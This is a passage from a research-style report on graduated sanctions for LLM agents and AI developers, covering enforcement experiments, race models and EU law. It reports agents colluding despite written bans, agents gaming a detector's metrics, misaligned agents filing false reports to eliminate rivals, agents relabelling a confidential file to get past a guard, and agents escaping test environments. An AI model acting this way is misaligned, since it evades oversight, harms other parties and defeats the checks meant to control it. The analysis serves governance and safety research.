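A firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds in which the market looks competitive again. It can hold up to three credits, which lose their value over ten rounds, and spending one lowers its fine by one level. The ladder therefore eases sanctions both as time passes and when there is evidence of compliance.

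Firms get no relief while the market for a product is too concentrated, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. The index is 0.5 if two firms share a market equally and 1 if one firm has it all. The limit for relief is 0.65, so in a market with two firms, one may still have about 77%.

The first fine, 35%, is larger than the gain from one round of collusion. A firm that earns $1,800 by dividing the market gains only $356 over what it would earn by competing, and the fine would take $630. If every colluding round carried the same chance of a fine, that chance would have to exceed 57% to make collusion unprofitable. With a 75% fine the threshold would be 26%, and with a 100% fine it would be 20%.

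Suspension is an awkward penalty in a market with only two firms because it gives the remaining firm a monopoly in both products. That firm can earn about $3,025 a round while its partner is suspended, and buyers face even less competition than before.

### What happened in the market

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the two firms running on either the same model or different ones. It compared three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion that carried no penalties, and the ladder. Each condition had 90 runs.

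Each run received a tier based on how far concentration and specialisation exceeded the levels expected from competing firms. Tier 0 means no excess and tier 4 means severe collusion.

| Outcome | No rules | Written prohibition | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
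| Firms' combined profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The ladder lowered the mean tier for all six combinations of models. The prohibition lowered the mean for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. No run in any condition reached tier 0, so the ladder reduced the signs of collusion but never eliminated them. Part of the fall in profit came from the fines themselves.

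Over the 90 runs with the ladder, the enforcer issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It blocked 244 requests for suspension because the suspected collusion had not lasted long enough. Firms earned 30 credits and spent 24 of them. At least one firm received a sanction in 81 runs, and the first sanction took effect around round five on average.

These numbers show that the agents in most runs broke the rules, either because they were testing the limits or because they failed to see that they were breaking them, and the enforcer had to act. Credits were rare compared with fines, so this route back to good standing played only a small part.

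### Why the ladder may not deserve all the credit

*Institutional AI* reports no comparison with a flat fine or a permanent penalty in its main results or appendices. While tuning the ladder, the researchers ran a small set of trials that varied the prominence of fines, the timing and number of credits, and how long fine levels persisted, but they do not publish the results. The experiment therefore shows that the whole package reduced signs of collusion, but not whether rising fines worked better than constant ones or temporary penalties worked better than permanent ones.

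As part of the package, each firm also received a notice every round of its own status and its rival's, with recovery instructions such as "Diversify across commodities". A firm that followed this instruction would lower its collusion tier even if it ignored the fines. The written prohibition also included an instruction not to specialise, but firms under it received no feedback on their conduct. The comparison between the two conditions therefore mixes the effect of penalties with the effect of repeated, personal guidance.

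The detector and the final grade also rely on the same two measures, concentration and specialisation, so firms could learn to keep both low and still collude. Suppose each firm makes 27.5 units of each product. Both markets are then evenly split and neither firm specialises, so the run would count as tier 0. Yet each firm would earn about $1,512 a round, more than the $1,444 it earns by competing, because both restrict output to keep prices high. The detector might flag that their outputs had become unusually similar, but this would not affect the final grade. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents might exploit fixed thresholds.

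Reading the agents' reasoning might not expose such collusion either. In *Position* (2026), a conference paper on collusion among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 agents set prices for competing firms and tended to collude even when their prompts told them not to. The researchers could also steer the agents towards strong collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not detect this from the written reasoning. The researchers therefore argue that agents should have to pass tests of their behaviour before firms let them make market decisions.

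### Agents that misuse reporting

The detector in the Cournot market could see everything the firms produced. Where an enforcer relies on reports from other agents, the reports themselves can become a weapon. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated settings:

- **Social media:** Agents advertise products and compete for the votes of simulated users.
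- **Chatbots:** Pairs of agents answer the same request, and simulated users choose the better answer.
- **Fishing:** Agents share a lake in which the fish stock recovers unless they catch too many.

Each setting had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims about products. Half the agents were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three settings. They made others with prompts that ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to abuse the reporting system.

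In the simplest version, any report immediately and permanently removed the accused agent. The agents trained on bad advice and code filed many false reports in the social media and chatbot settings, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some reasoned explicitly that a report would eliminate a competitor. Compliant agents were soon being removed almost as fast as misaligned ones.

The same misaligned agents reported mostly real violations in the fishing setting. Overfishing by others reduced their own catch, so they had a selfish reason to report offenders. In the other two settings, removing any competitor helped them, whether or not it had broken a rule. But agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports, even in the fishing setting, that most agents were gone within three rounds.

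### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared this simple rule with four alternatives over 15 rounds. They scored each by how well it removed agents that broke the rules while sparing those that did not. Random removal would score 1, and higher is better. The three settings and four kinds of misaligned agent gave 12 tests.

| Mechanism | What happens after a report | Range of scores | Times ranked first |
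|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The enforcer removes the accused | 0.74–3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | A small language model checks the report, and the enforcer removes the accused if it confirms a violation | 0.92–5.07 | 2 |
| Backfire | As in Checked, but a rejected report leads to the reporter's removal | 0.72–6.83 | 5 |
| RepVote | The model checks only when the reporters are credible enough | 1.25–7.65 | 1 |
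| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but credibility falls faster with each false report | 1.77–4.47 | 4 |

RepVote gives each agent a reliability score based on the v reports that the model has confirmed and the f reports that it has rejected:

reliability = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When agents report someone, the enforcer adds up the reporters' scores, and the model checks the accusation once the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can trigger a check alone, while an agent with a poor record needs support from others or has to report again.

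The weakness of this formula is that true reports make up for false ones. An agent that files equal numbers of each ends up with a score of about 1/2 and can keep making trouble. EscRepVote makes the first false report count k times as much as a true one, the second 2k times as much, and so on:

reliability = (2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

The table shows the effect on an agent that has filed no true reports, with k = 3, a value Ye and Steinhardt use in an example.

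| False reports so far | RepVote score | Reports needed for a check | EscRepVote score | Reports needed for a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 3 | 0.06 | 11 |

An agent can recover its score, but recovery slows with each false report. Returning to 2/3 takes six true reports after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. An honest agent can therefore recover fairly soon from a single mistake, but a habitual false accuser has almost no chance of recovering.

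EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 tests and needed less checking than the Checked mechanism in eight. But the only penalty it escalates is a reporter's loss of credibility. Under all five mechanisms, the penalty for breaking the setting's rules is permanent removal, and Ye and Steinhardt leave other penalties to future work. Their result therefore cannot support a ladder of warnings, fines and suspensions for breaking those rules.

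It does offer a rough comparison of permanent and graded penalties for *false reporting*. Backfire permanently removes an agent after one rejected report, while EscRepVote reduces its influence step by step. EscRepVote scored higher in seven tests and Backfire in five. In the chatbot test that included agents trained on bad advice and code, EscRepVote scored 2.39 and Backfire 0.72, because Backfire also removed compliant agents that had made an honest mistake or had a true report wrongly rejected by the model. When the prompt explicitly told chatbot agents to abuse reporting, Backfire scored 6.83 and EscRepVote 1.83.

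This fits escalation theory, in which a light first penalty suits accidental offences and a heavy one suits calculated offences. The comparison is imperfect because EscRepVote also combines several reporters' scores before the model checks anything. An enforcer that does not know what kind of agents it will face has good reason to prefer EscRepVote, whose worst score was by far the highest of the five.

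The scores measure only how well the enforcer sorted agents, not whether the survivors behaved better because they feared removal.

### A ladder that nobody climbed

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) simulated a full ladder of sanctions but did not manage to test it. Its rules govern AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base by proposing entries and voting on them. Repeated violations bring a warning, then a limit on how often the agent may act, then a suspension of privileges, and finally a ban. Because an agent may not remember past sanctions, the software enforces each restriction directly and lets the agent and its operator look up the agent's current status.

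The design quarantines an agent whose errors look random, so its votes count for less and its entries wait longer for review. Quarantine does not move the agent up the ladder, but the ordinary sanctions apply if its operator fails to repair it in time. In the credit pool, such a rule would spare an owner whose agent overdrew because of a logging fault, provided the owner fixed the fault in time.

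Johnson simulated 100 agents over 500 rounds, with 30 runs in each of two scenarios. In the harsher one, only a quarter of the agents were honest. No agent in any run accumulated enough violations within the 50-round window to receive even the first sanction. When Johnson switched the sanctions off, the share of accepted entries that were good stayed exactly the same, at 82.6% in the milder scenario and 80.7% in the harsher one.

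No agent ever triggered a sanction. Johnson suggests that the reputation system may have reduced the influence of bad agents before they reached the ladder, or that the thresholds were too lenient. Deterrence cannot explain this, because the agents followed scripts and could not change their behavior to avoid a penalty. The results tables add to the uncertainty because they list 3% to 7% of honest and faulty agents as sanctioned under the full rules.

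Two other parts of the design did help. Hiding votes until everyone had voted raised the share of good entries by more than 8 percentage points, because it stopped some agents from copying others with a high reputation. Giving more weight to voters with a good record added 3 points in the milder scenario and 7 in the harsher one. A designer with limited time might get more from such measures than from a detailed schedule of penalties.

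### Blocking a violation instead of punishing it

An enforcer can also block a forbidden action before it takes effect, as the hard limit did in Alqithami's simulations. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) studied this in POLIS, a set of five experiments totalling 5,280 episodes. In the main experiment, an agent at organisation Alpha has a confidential file and a task that needs a specialist. The agent can use a specialist at Alpha or a more rewarding one at another organisation, Beta, but Beta may receive the file only with approval.

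An agent earns 10 for sending the file to Beta, 9 for asking for approval first, and between 2 and 10 for using Alpha's own specialist, depending on the episode. Without any rules, agents never sent the file improperly when using the specialist also earned 10, but did so in 20.8% of episodes when it earned 2. A larger temptation thus led to more violations, even though asking for approval earned only 1 less than sending the file without it.

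The table compares six sets of rules, with 384 episodes each. A guard is a program that blocks forbidden actions.

| Rules | Violations | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 93.2% |
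| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

The detailed written rule and the better guard both prevented every violation. Agents given the written rule never attempted one, while agents under the guard attempted violations in 51 episodes and were blocked every time. After a block, the agent kept control and could try something else. It went on to finish the task properly in 44 of those episodes and did not finish in the other seven.

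The weaker guard failed because some agents changed the file's label. An ordinary edit could make the file look shareable when its original restriction still applied. All 22 violations under this guard occurred in the 96 episodes designed to allow this, and DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them. In the 32 episodes where this guard blocked an attempt, agents went on to complete the task properly in 22 but got a later violation past it in eight. An enforcer that lets agents try again therefore needs a record they cannot alter, or a block may only prompt them to look for another way around the rule.

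A blocked agent loses the chance to gain from the violation but receives no further penalty, and its next request is treated the same as its first, so the guards are not sanctions in the sense used here. POLIS therefore shows that agents can often return to useful work after an intervention, but not that they learn to avoid the offence. The main experiment also involves less social interaction than the paper's title suggests, because only one language model makes decisions in each episode.

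The written rule in POLIS was easier to follow than the prohibition in the Cournot experiment, which may explain why the rule succeeded and the prohibition barely helped. POLIS forbade one recognisable action and named the permitted alternatives, one of which had almost as high a payoff. The Cournot prohibition covered a pattern that develops over many rounds, and it included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit. An agent could easily believe it was obeying this rule while concentrating on its cheaper product.

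A separate POLIS experiment resembles the credit pool more closely. Four agents each requested a share of 100 units of computing power, and the system counted no request above 30. Among agents that needed less than 30 units and were told to serve only their own side, none of 256 requested exactly 30 when the limit was hidden, compared with seven when it was visible. When agents were told to maximise everyone's welfare, showing them the limit raised the number from 2 to 16. Adding a sentence that asked agents to request only what they needed brought both numbers to zero. A published limit can thus become a target, so telling agents how much they may take before a ladder's first penalty could lead some to request more than they need.

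### Separating the ladder from the rest

Of these studies, POLIS comes closest to isolating single causes. Its two guards faced the same tasks, and its visible and hidden limits on computing power differed only in whether agents knew the limit. But the written rules gave agents different information than the guards did, so Abdullah X compares them only as complete packages. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a stricter benchmark, in which the agents and their task stay fixed and only the rule for who bears the consequences changes.

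The Cournot experiment could apply the same principle to its ladder by changing one feature at a time:

| Version of the ladder | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| The same notices, but no fines | Do penalties add anything to the guidance? |
| The same fines, but no advice to diversify | Can firms work out for themselves how to comply? |
| A constant fine that takes the same total from colluding firms | Do rising fines work better than flat ones? |
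| Fines that continue for the rest of the game once they start | Does a way back improve conduct? |
| The same ladder, with collusion graded by total output and prices | Did the firms stop colluding or only change how they did it? |

Making suspensions permanent would be a poor way to test the effect of duration in this market, because the enforcer imposed only 12 suspensions in 90 runs. Fines that never end would affect many more firms.

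Such differences would probably be smaller than the effect of the whole package, which lowered the mean tier by 1.28. If results varied as much from run to run as they did under the original ladder, 90 runs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 tiers. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 340 runs per version.

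## Could temporary sanctions hold AI developers to an agreement?

Suppose the companies that train the most capable AI models agree to limit risky training runs and complete certain safety tests before each larger run. A company cooperates by keeping to these terms, and defects by secretly training beyond the limit or skipping the tests. A round is the time between compliance checks, perhaps three months.

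If the payoffs resembled those of the credit pool, two or three rounds of punishment would deter a patient company. But a company that thinks racing could end in disaster may not want to defect at all. And if one defection could win a permanent lead, the temptation may be far larger than in the credit pool.

### When a company would rather be cautious

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both remarks and models two firms whose technology could end both firms' profits. In the model, if the danger is high compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop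 as long as the other stops too.

Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt. A company has no reason to defect while the others cooperate, so g is negative and cooperation needs no punishment. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out when the race has this structure. In its model, a side that builds a superintelligent system alone either wins a prize or causes a disaster, and nothing changes if nobody builds one. Building alone is unattractive when

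chance of disaster > prize/(prize + loss from disaster).

If the disaster is nine times as bad as the prize is good, any chance above 10% is enough. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

Companies may disagree about these numbers. Suppose two companies think a disaster would be nine times as bad as the prize is good, but one puts the chance of disaster at 2% and the other at 20%. The first faces a prisoner's dilemma and needs a deterrent, while the second does not. Even two cautious companies may race, because a company that expects its rival to race is better off racing too. Sanctions can still help them by giving each a reason to believe that the other will hold back.

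The post treats building as a single decision, which leaves no time for sanctions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can instead change their development speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. While the leading firm is above the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing no faster than the threshold.

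If racing is not very dangerous, no threat can keep the firms pacing. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the threat of a race can sustain pacing. If racing is very dangerous, firms can pace without any threat, and it is no longer an equilibrium for each to race whatever the other does. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society.

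### What race models say about sanctions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's system causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. It is 0 if the team is indifferent and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

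The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities also range from 0 to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capabilities | Chance of disaster if every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing one another's capabilities makes the race more dangerous here, because a leader with a close rival has to take more risks to stay ahead. This doesn't necessarily undermine the usual case for transparency, because the teams choose only once and can't respond to what they learn. In a repeated game, companies can use the same information to respond to a defection. Checks that show whether a company has kept to the limits, but not how close its rivals are, might provide this benefit with less danger.

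*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds sanctions to the multi-round race introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round, a company either pays for safety precautions and advances one step, or skips them and advances faster, for example by 1.5 steps. The first company to finish wins a prize far larger than its earnings along the way. A company that skipped precautions may lose everything in a disaster that harms nobody else. Over time, companies copy the strategies that earn more.

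With a speed of 1.5, the effect of sanctions depends on the risk:

| Chance of disaster if a company always skips precautions | What companies end up doing | What is best for them together | Effect of a cheap, strong sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip precautions | Discourages worthwhile risks |
| 33% to 78% | Skip precautions | Take precautions | Makes precautions more common |
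| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take precautions | Changes little |

Tit-for-tat makes no difference in this model. By the time a company copies its rival's first unsafe move, it is already half a step behind, and it loses the prize.

The sanction instead slows the offender down. Suppose a company can slow an unsafe rival by 1 step per round, but doing so slows the company itself by 0.3. After the first round, the offender advances 0.5 steps per round and the punisher 0.7. In a race of 100 steps, the punisher finishes after about 142 rounds, while the offender would need 198. If punishing slowed the punisher by a full step per round, it would stop moving and the offender would win.

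Han and colleagues use "over-regulation" to mean the loss of worthwhile risk-taking, but they count only the companies' payoffs when judging what is worthwhile. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, skipping precautions would be best overall only when the chance of disaster was below about 3%, rather than 33%. The model therefore overstates the risk of over-regulation for technologies that endanger the public.

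Another option is to reward safe developers by helping them move faster. This avoids over-regulation, but in the middle range it usually reduces unsafe behaviour less than punishment does.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models sanctions that apply only to companies that promised to take precautions and then skipped them. When the risk is low, most companies in the model decline to commit and take risks openly. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, most commit and punish violators. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. This supports limiting sanctions to breaches of agreed terms, but a dangerous company could then avoid them by staying outside the agreement.

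Both papers show that slowing an offender can remove the advantage of defecting. But because they use a sanction of constant size and strategies that do not change in response to it, the papers do not show whether a company would return to compliance after a temporary sanction.

### When one defection wins a lasting lead

An illustrative calculation shows how a lasting lead weakens deterrence. Suppose a defection has a probability w of winning the race before sanctions start. The winner receives a prize worth W in total and no longer needs the agreement. If the defection doesn't win, k rounds of mutual defection follow, and then cooperation resumes. R is each company's payoff from a round of mutual cooperation.

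A company that defects gains g now. With probability w, it also exchanges all future cooperation, worth R/(1 − δ) from the next round, for the prize. With probability 1 − w, it faces the punishment. Defecting therefore does not pay when

g + δw(W − R/(1 − δ)) ≤ (1 − w)ℓδ(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ).

The table uses the invented values R = 2, g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9, which make permanent cooperation worth 20. Each entry is the highest w at which the punishment still deters defection.

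| Value of the prize, W | Two rounds | Three rounds | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Extending the punishment beyond three rounds matters a great deal here, though it made little difference in the credit pool. With a prize of 30, permanent punishment deters a company with a 40% chance of winning, while a three-round punishment fails to deter a company whose chance is above 13%. The punishment has to outweigh the chance of winning the prize as well as the immediate gain, and a company that wins never faces it. With a prize of 100, even permanent punishment fails once the chance of winning is much above 10%.

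W has to account for the winner's own risk from a disaster. If a safe victory is worth 30 and a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, a one-in-three chance of disaster reduces W to 20. Two rounds of punishment can then deter a company with a 40% chance of winning. Companies' beliefs about how dangerous the technology is may therefore matter more than the length of the punishment.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar argument to compare agreements between two states or blocs. It judges their stability by how much defecting first improves a party's chance of winning. An agreement that reduces the chance of catastrophe more is also more stable, because a defector gives up more safety.

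### Punishing without a race

If the other companies punish a defector by racing too, they endanger people who have no part in the agreement. Suppose each round of racing carries a 1% chance of a disaster that harms the public. The risk is about 2% over two rounds and about 10% over ten, and a disaster is almost certain if the race never ends. Punishment triggered by a false alarm would create the same danger. Longer punishments may be needed because a defector could gain a lasting lead, but they also expose outsiders to more risk.

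An experiment suggests that a race started as a punishment could be hard to stop. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports results from 338 participants, who were paired and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development advanced them one step, while unsafe development advanced them 1.5 steps but increased their own risk of a setback. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had chosen unsafe development. Falling behind also tended to make unsafe choices more likely.

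These findings come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, and the participants weren't running AI companies. Still, the results suggest that a company may respond to retaliation by taking more risks, especially if the retaliation leaves it behind its competitors.

A targeted sanction would punish the offender while the other companies kept to the agreement. Han and colleagues (2020) suggest that companies could slow an unsafe rival by reporting it to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to share or collaborate with it. The table compares three possible sanctions.

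| Sanction | How it hurts the offender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Less computing power | Delays its next large training run | It may cut safety work as well |
| Loss of market access | Reduces its revenue | It can keep training with money it already has |
| Exclusion from shared research | Makes it repeat work that others have done | A company that is ahead may not need the research |

A targeted sanction can also be harsher than a race, so it can be shorter. If the prize is 30 and w is 0.2, deterrence takes five rounds of racing. A targeted sanction would need only three rounds if it reduced the offender's payoff by 1.44 per round, or 72% of its payoff under the agreement. Imposing such a sanction requires an enforcer that controls something the offender needs, such as computer chips or access to a large market.

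Taking away computing power does not always make development safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always speeds the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. But in a market with few firms, it also lowers the risk that AGI's arrival ends in disaster, because the firms put some of the extra resources into safety. The model doesn't cover a sanction on a single offender, but it gives a reason to restrict large training runs while leaving enough computing power for safety tests.

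### Keeping a lead from becoming permanent

An agreement can also reduce w, the chance that a defecting company wins before sanctions take effect, most directly by detecting defection early. If a racing company has a 2% chance per month of winning, w is about 6% when detection takes three months, 11% when it takes six and 22% when it takes a year. With the numbers above and a prize of 30, deterrence then requires two, three and six rounds of mutual defection, respectively. These figures understate the value of early detection, because they assume that a company gains no more from a year of undetected racing than from three months.

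*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm can race unseen during the lag and keep the resulting lead after its rival responds. The agreement can survive a longer lag when the danger is greater. With the growth and discount rates from one of the paper's examples, and a constant rate of disaster above the threshold, it survives no lag if that rate is 0.5 and any lag if it is 1. Raising the rate from 0.75 to 0.9 more than doubles the longest lag it can survive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by tracking models before their release.

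It also helps if the agreement lets companies increase their training runs only gradually, with a check after each increase. If winning took four violations in a row and each had an even chance of escaping notice, a company would complete all four undetected only about 6% of the time. However, more frequent checks cost money, and companies may object to the delay.

A sanction can also remove the lead itself, for example by requiring an offender to shelve the model it trained in breach of the limits or to pause until its rivals catch up. If w is 0.2 and such measures cancel three-quarters of the leads before they decide the race, w falls to 0.05 and two rounds of punishment are enough.

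A sanction that ends on a fixed date may leave the offender still ahead, which makes its next defection more dangerous. Suppose a first violation has a 6% chance of winning, and the remaining lead raises the chance to 12% for a second. Two rounds of punishment would be enough to deter the first violation on its own, but not the second. A company that foresees this also has more reason to commit the first violation.

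*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a response that lasts until the leading firm has lost its lead. If one firm gets ahead, the other develops at top speed until it draws level. The leader pauses in the meantime, unless its lead or its distance above the safety threshold is so large that pausing isn't worthwhile. Both then wait for the threshold to rise to their level. Suppose the leader is one month of full-speed work ahead of both its rival and the threshold, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. The rival draws level after one month, and the firms resume pacing together a month later.

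With the profit function used in most of the paper, this temporary response can sustain pacing at the same minimum level of danger as a threat to race forever. It adds no danger while the rival catches up, because the risk in this model depends only on the leading firm. In practice, a second firm with a dangerous AI system could add to the risk. The equivalence also assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately.

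### New entrants and unequal companies

New companies make an agreement harder to sustain even if they never break its terms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms put a larger share of their resources into speed as their number grows. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in a summary from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win. But in the model, if one firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors slow down too.

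Entrants also reduce the value of future cooperation. Suppose there is a 10% chance each round that an outsider wins the race and leaves the members of the agreement with nothing. This lowers δ from 0.9 to 0.81. With a prize of 30, the highest w at which a two-round punishment still works falls from 0.07 to 0.03, and the limit for permanent punishment falls from 0.44 to 0.16. The outsider's chances may rise further if members slow down under the agreement. Sanctions would have to reach a company that never signed the agreement, perhaps through its chip suppliers or customers.

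A leader needs a longer sanction than a weaker rival because it has a better chance (w) of turning a violation into a lasting lead. Deterring a leader with a w of 0.2 takes five rounds of racing, while two rounds are enough for an otherwise identical rival with a w of 0.02.

A company that is far behind may have little to lose by defecting, even if it is unlikely to win. Suppose it earns 1.2 per round under the agreement, 1 in a race and 2.2 by defecting alone. Deterring it would take eight rounds of racing, even if it had no chance of winning the prize. If the other companies shared enough revenue to raise its earnings under the agreement to 1.6, and it lost that revenue by defecting, two rounds would be enough.

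## What sanctions do AI developers face today?

AI companies have signed no binding agreement to limit their training runs, so any sanctions on them come mainly from laws. The strongest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act. By early December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic under the act but had not opened formal proceedings against either. In the United States, California's law on the most capable ("frontier") models has applied since January 2026, and frontier-model laws in Illinois and New York take effect on 1 January 2027.

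| Rules | Who detects a breach | How the sanction scales | When it ends | How the developer regains its standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, relying heavily on developers' reports | A fine of up to 3% of turnover, or removal of a model from the market | A fine ends once paid; removal has no set end | It fixes the problem or accepts binding commitments |
| Illinois | The state, through developers' reports, auditors and employees | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Once paid | It can operate throughout |
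| New York | The state, mainly through developers' reports | As in Illinois | Once paid | It can operate throughout |
| California | The state, through developers' reports and employees | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity | Once paid | It can operate throughout |
| White House accord | An outside auditor | No legal penalty | – | – |

### Fines and market bans in the EU

The Commission supervises companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under *Article 101*, published by the European Commission, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a request to correct a fault. When setting the fine, the Commission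 must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, and any commitments the provider has made. The provider has a right to be heard, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These fines are proportionate, but the maximum does not rise for repeat offenders. It may also be too low to deter a profitable offence. Suppose a company could launch a model a month early by skipping safety tests, and the model brings in 40% of the company's annual revenue. The extra month is worth about 3.3% of annual revenue, slightly more than the maximum fine of 3%. Costs would reduce the gain, but the Commission might miss the breach. If it detected half of such breaches, even maximum fines would average only 1.5% of turnover per breach. The cap is also based on the preceding year's turnover, so for a company whose revenue has since tripled, it is only 1% of current revenue.

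In the EU, national authorities enforce most rules on how companies use AI. The EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets three tiers of national fines, with maximums of 7%, 3% and 1% of turnover for most companies. The size of a fine depends partly on what the offender gained and whether it reported the offence itself. The highest tier covers banned practices. Since 2 December these have included AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court, so detection does not depend on the developer. Many other duties do not apply yet. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the new dates for rules on high-risk systems,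 such as those used in recruitment or medical devices.

Losing access to the European market could hurt a developer far more than a fine. *Article 93*, also published by the Commission, lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company that earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, about six weeks of complete exclusion would cost as much in lost revenue as the maximum fine.

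The Commission can act before it has proved a breach. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows urgent interim measures that keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. It sets no maximum length for these measures. A fine can take longer, because the Commission has five years from the offence, or from the end of a continuing one, to impose it. Investigative steps restart this period, up to a total of ten years, which court cases can extend. If a company has a δ of 0.9 per quarter, a fine imposed two years after the offence has only 43% of the deterrent effect of an immediate one.

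A developer can also settle by offering measures to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can make these measures binding and declare the matter closed. It can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments, if the commitments were based on misleading information, or if the risks change significantly.

However, *Article 93* does not require developers to give up what they gained by breaking the rules. A developer could offer commitments once caught and keep the profit, just as it could after a warning that carries no penalty. The Commission can prevent this by refusing to settle with developers that broke the rules deliberately.

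### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. They do not yet cover models that were on the market before August 2025, for which PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the starting date.

The first step came later in August, when more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received questions from the EU, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

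On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Developers have to report such incidents, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they had done so. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. Companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

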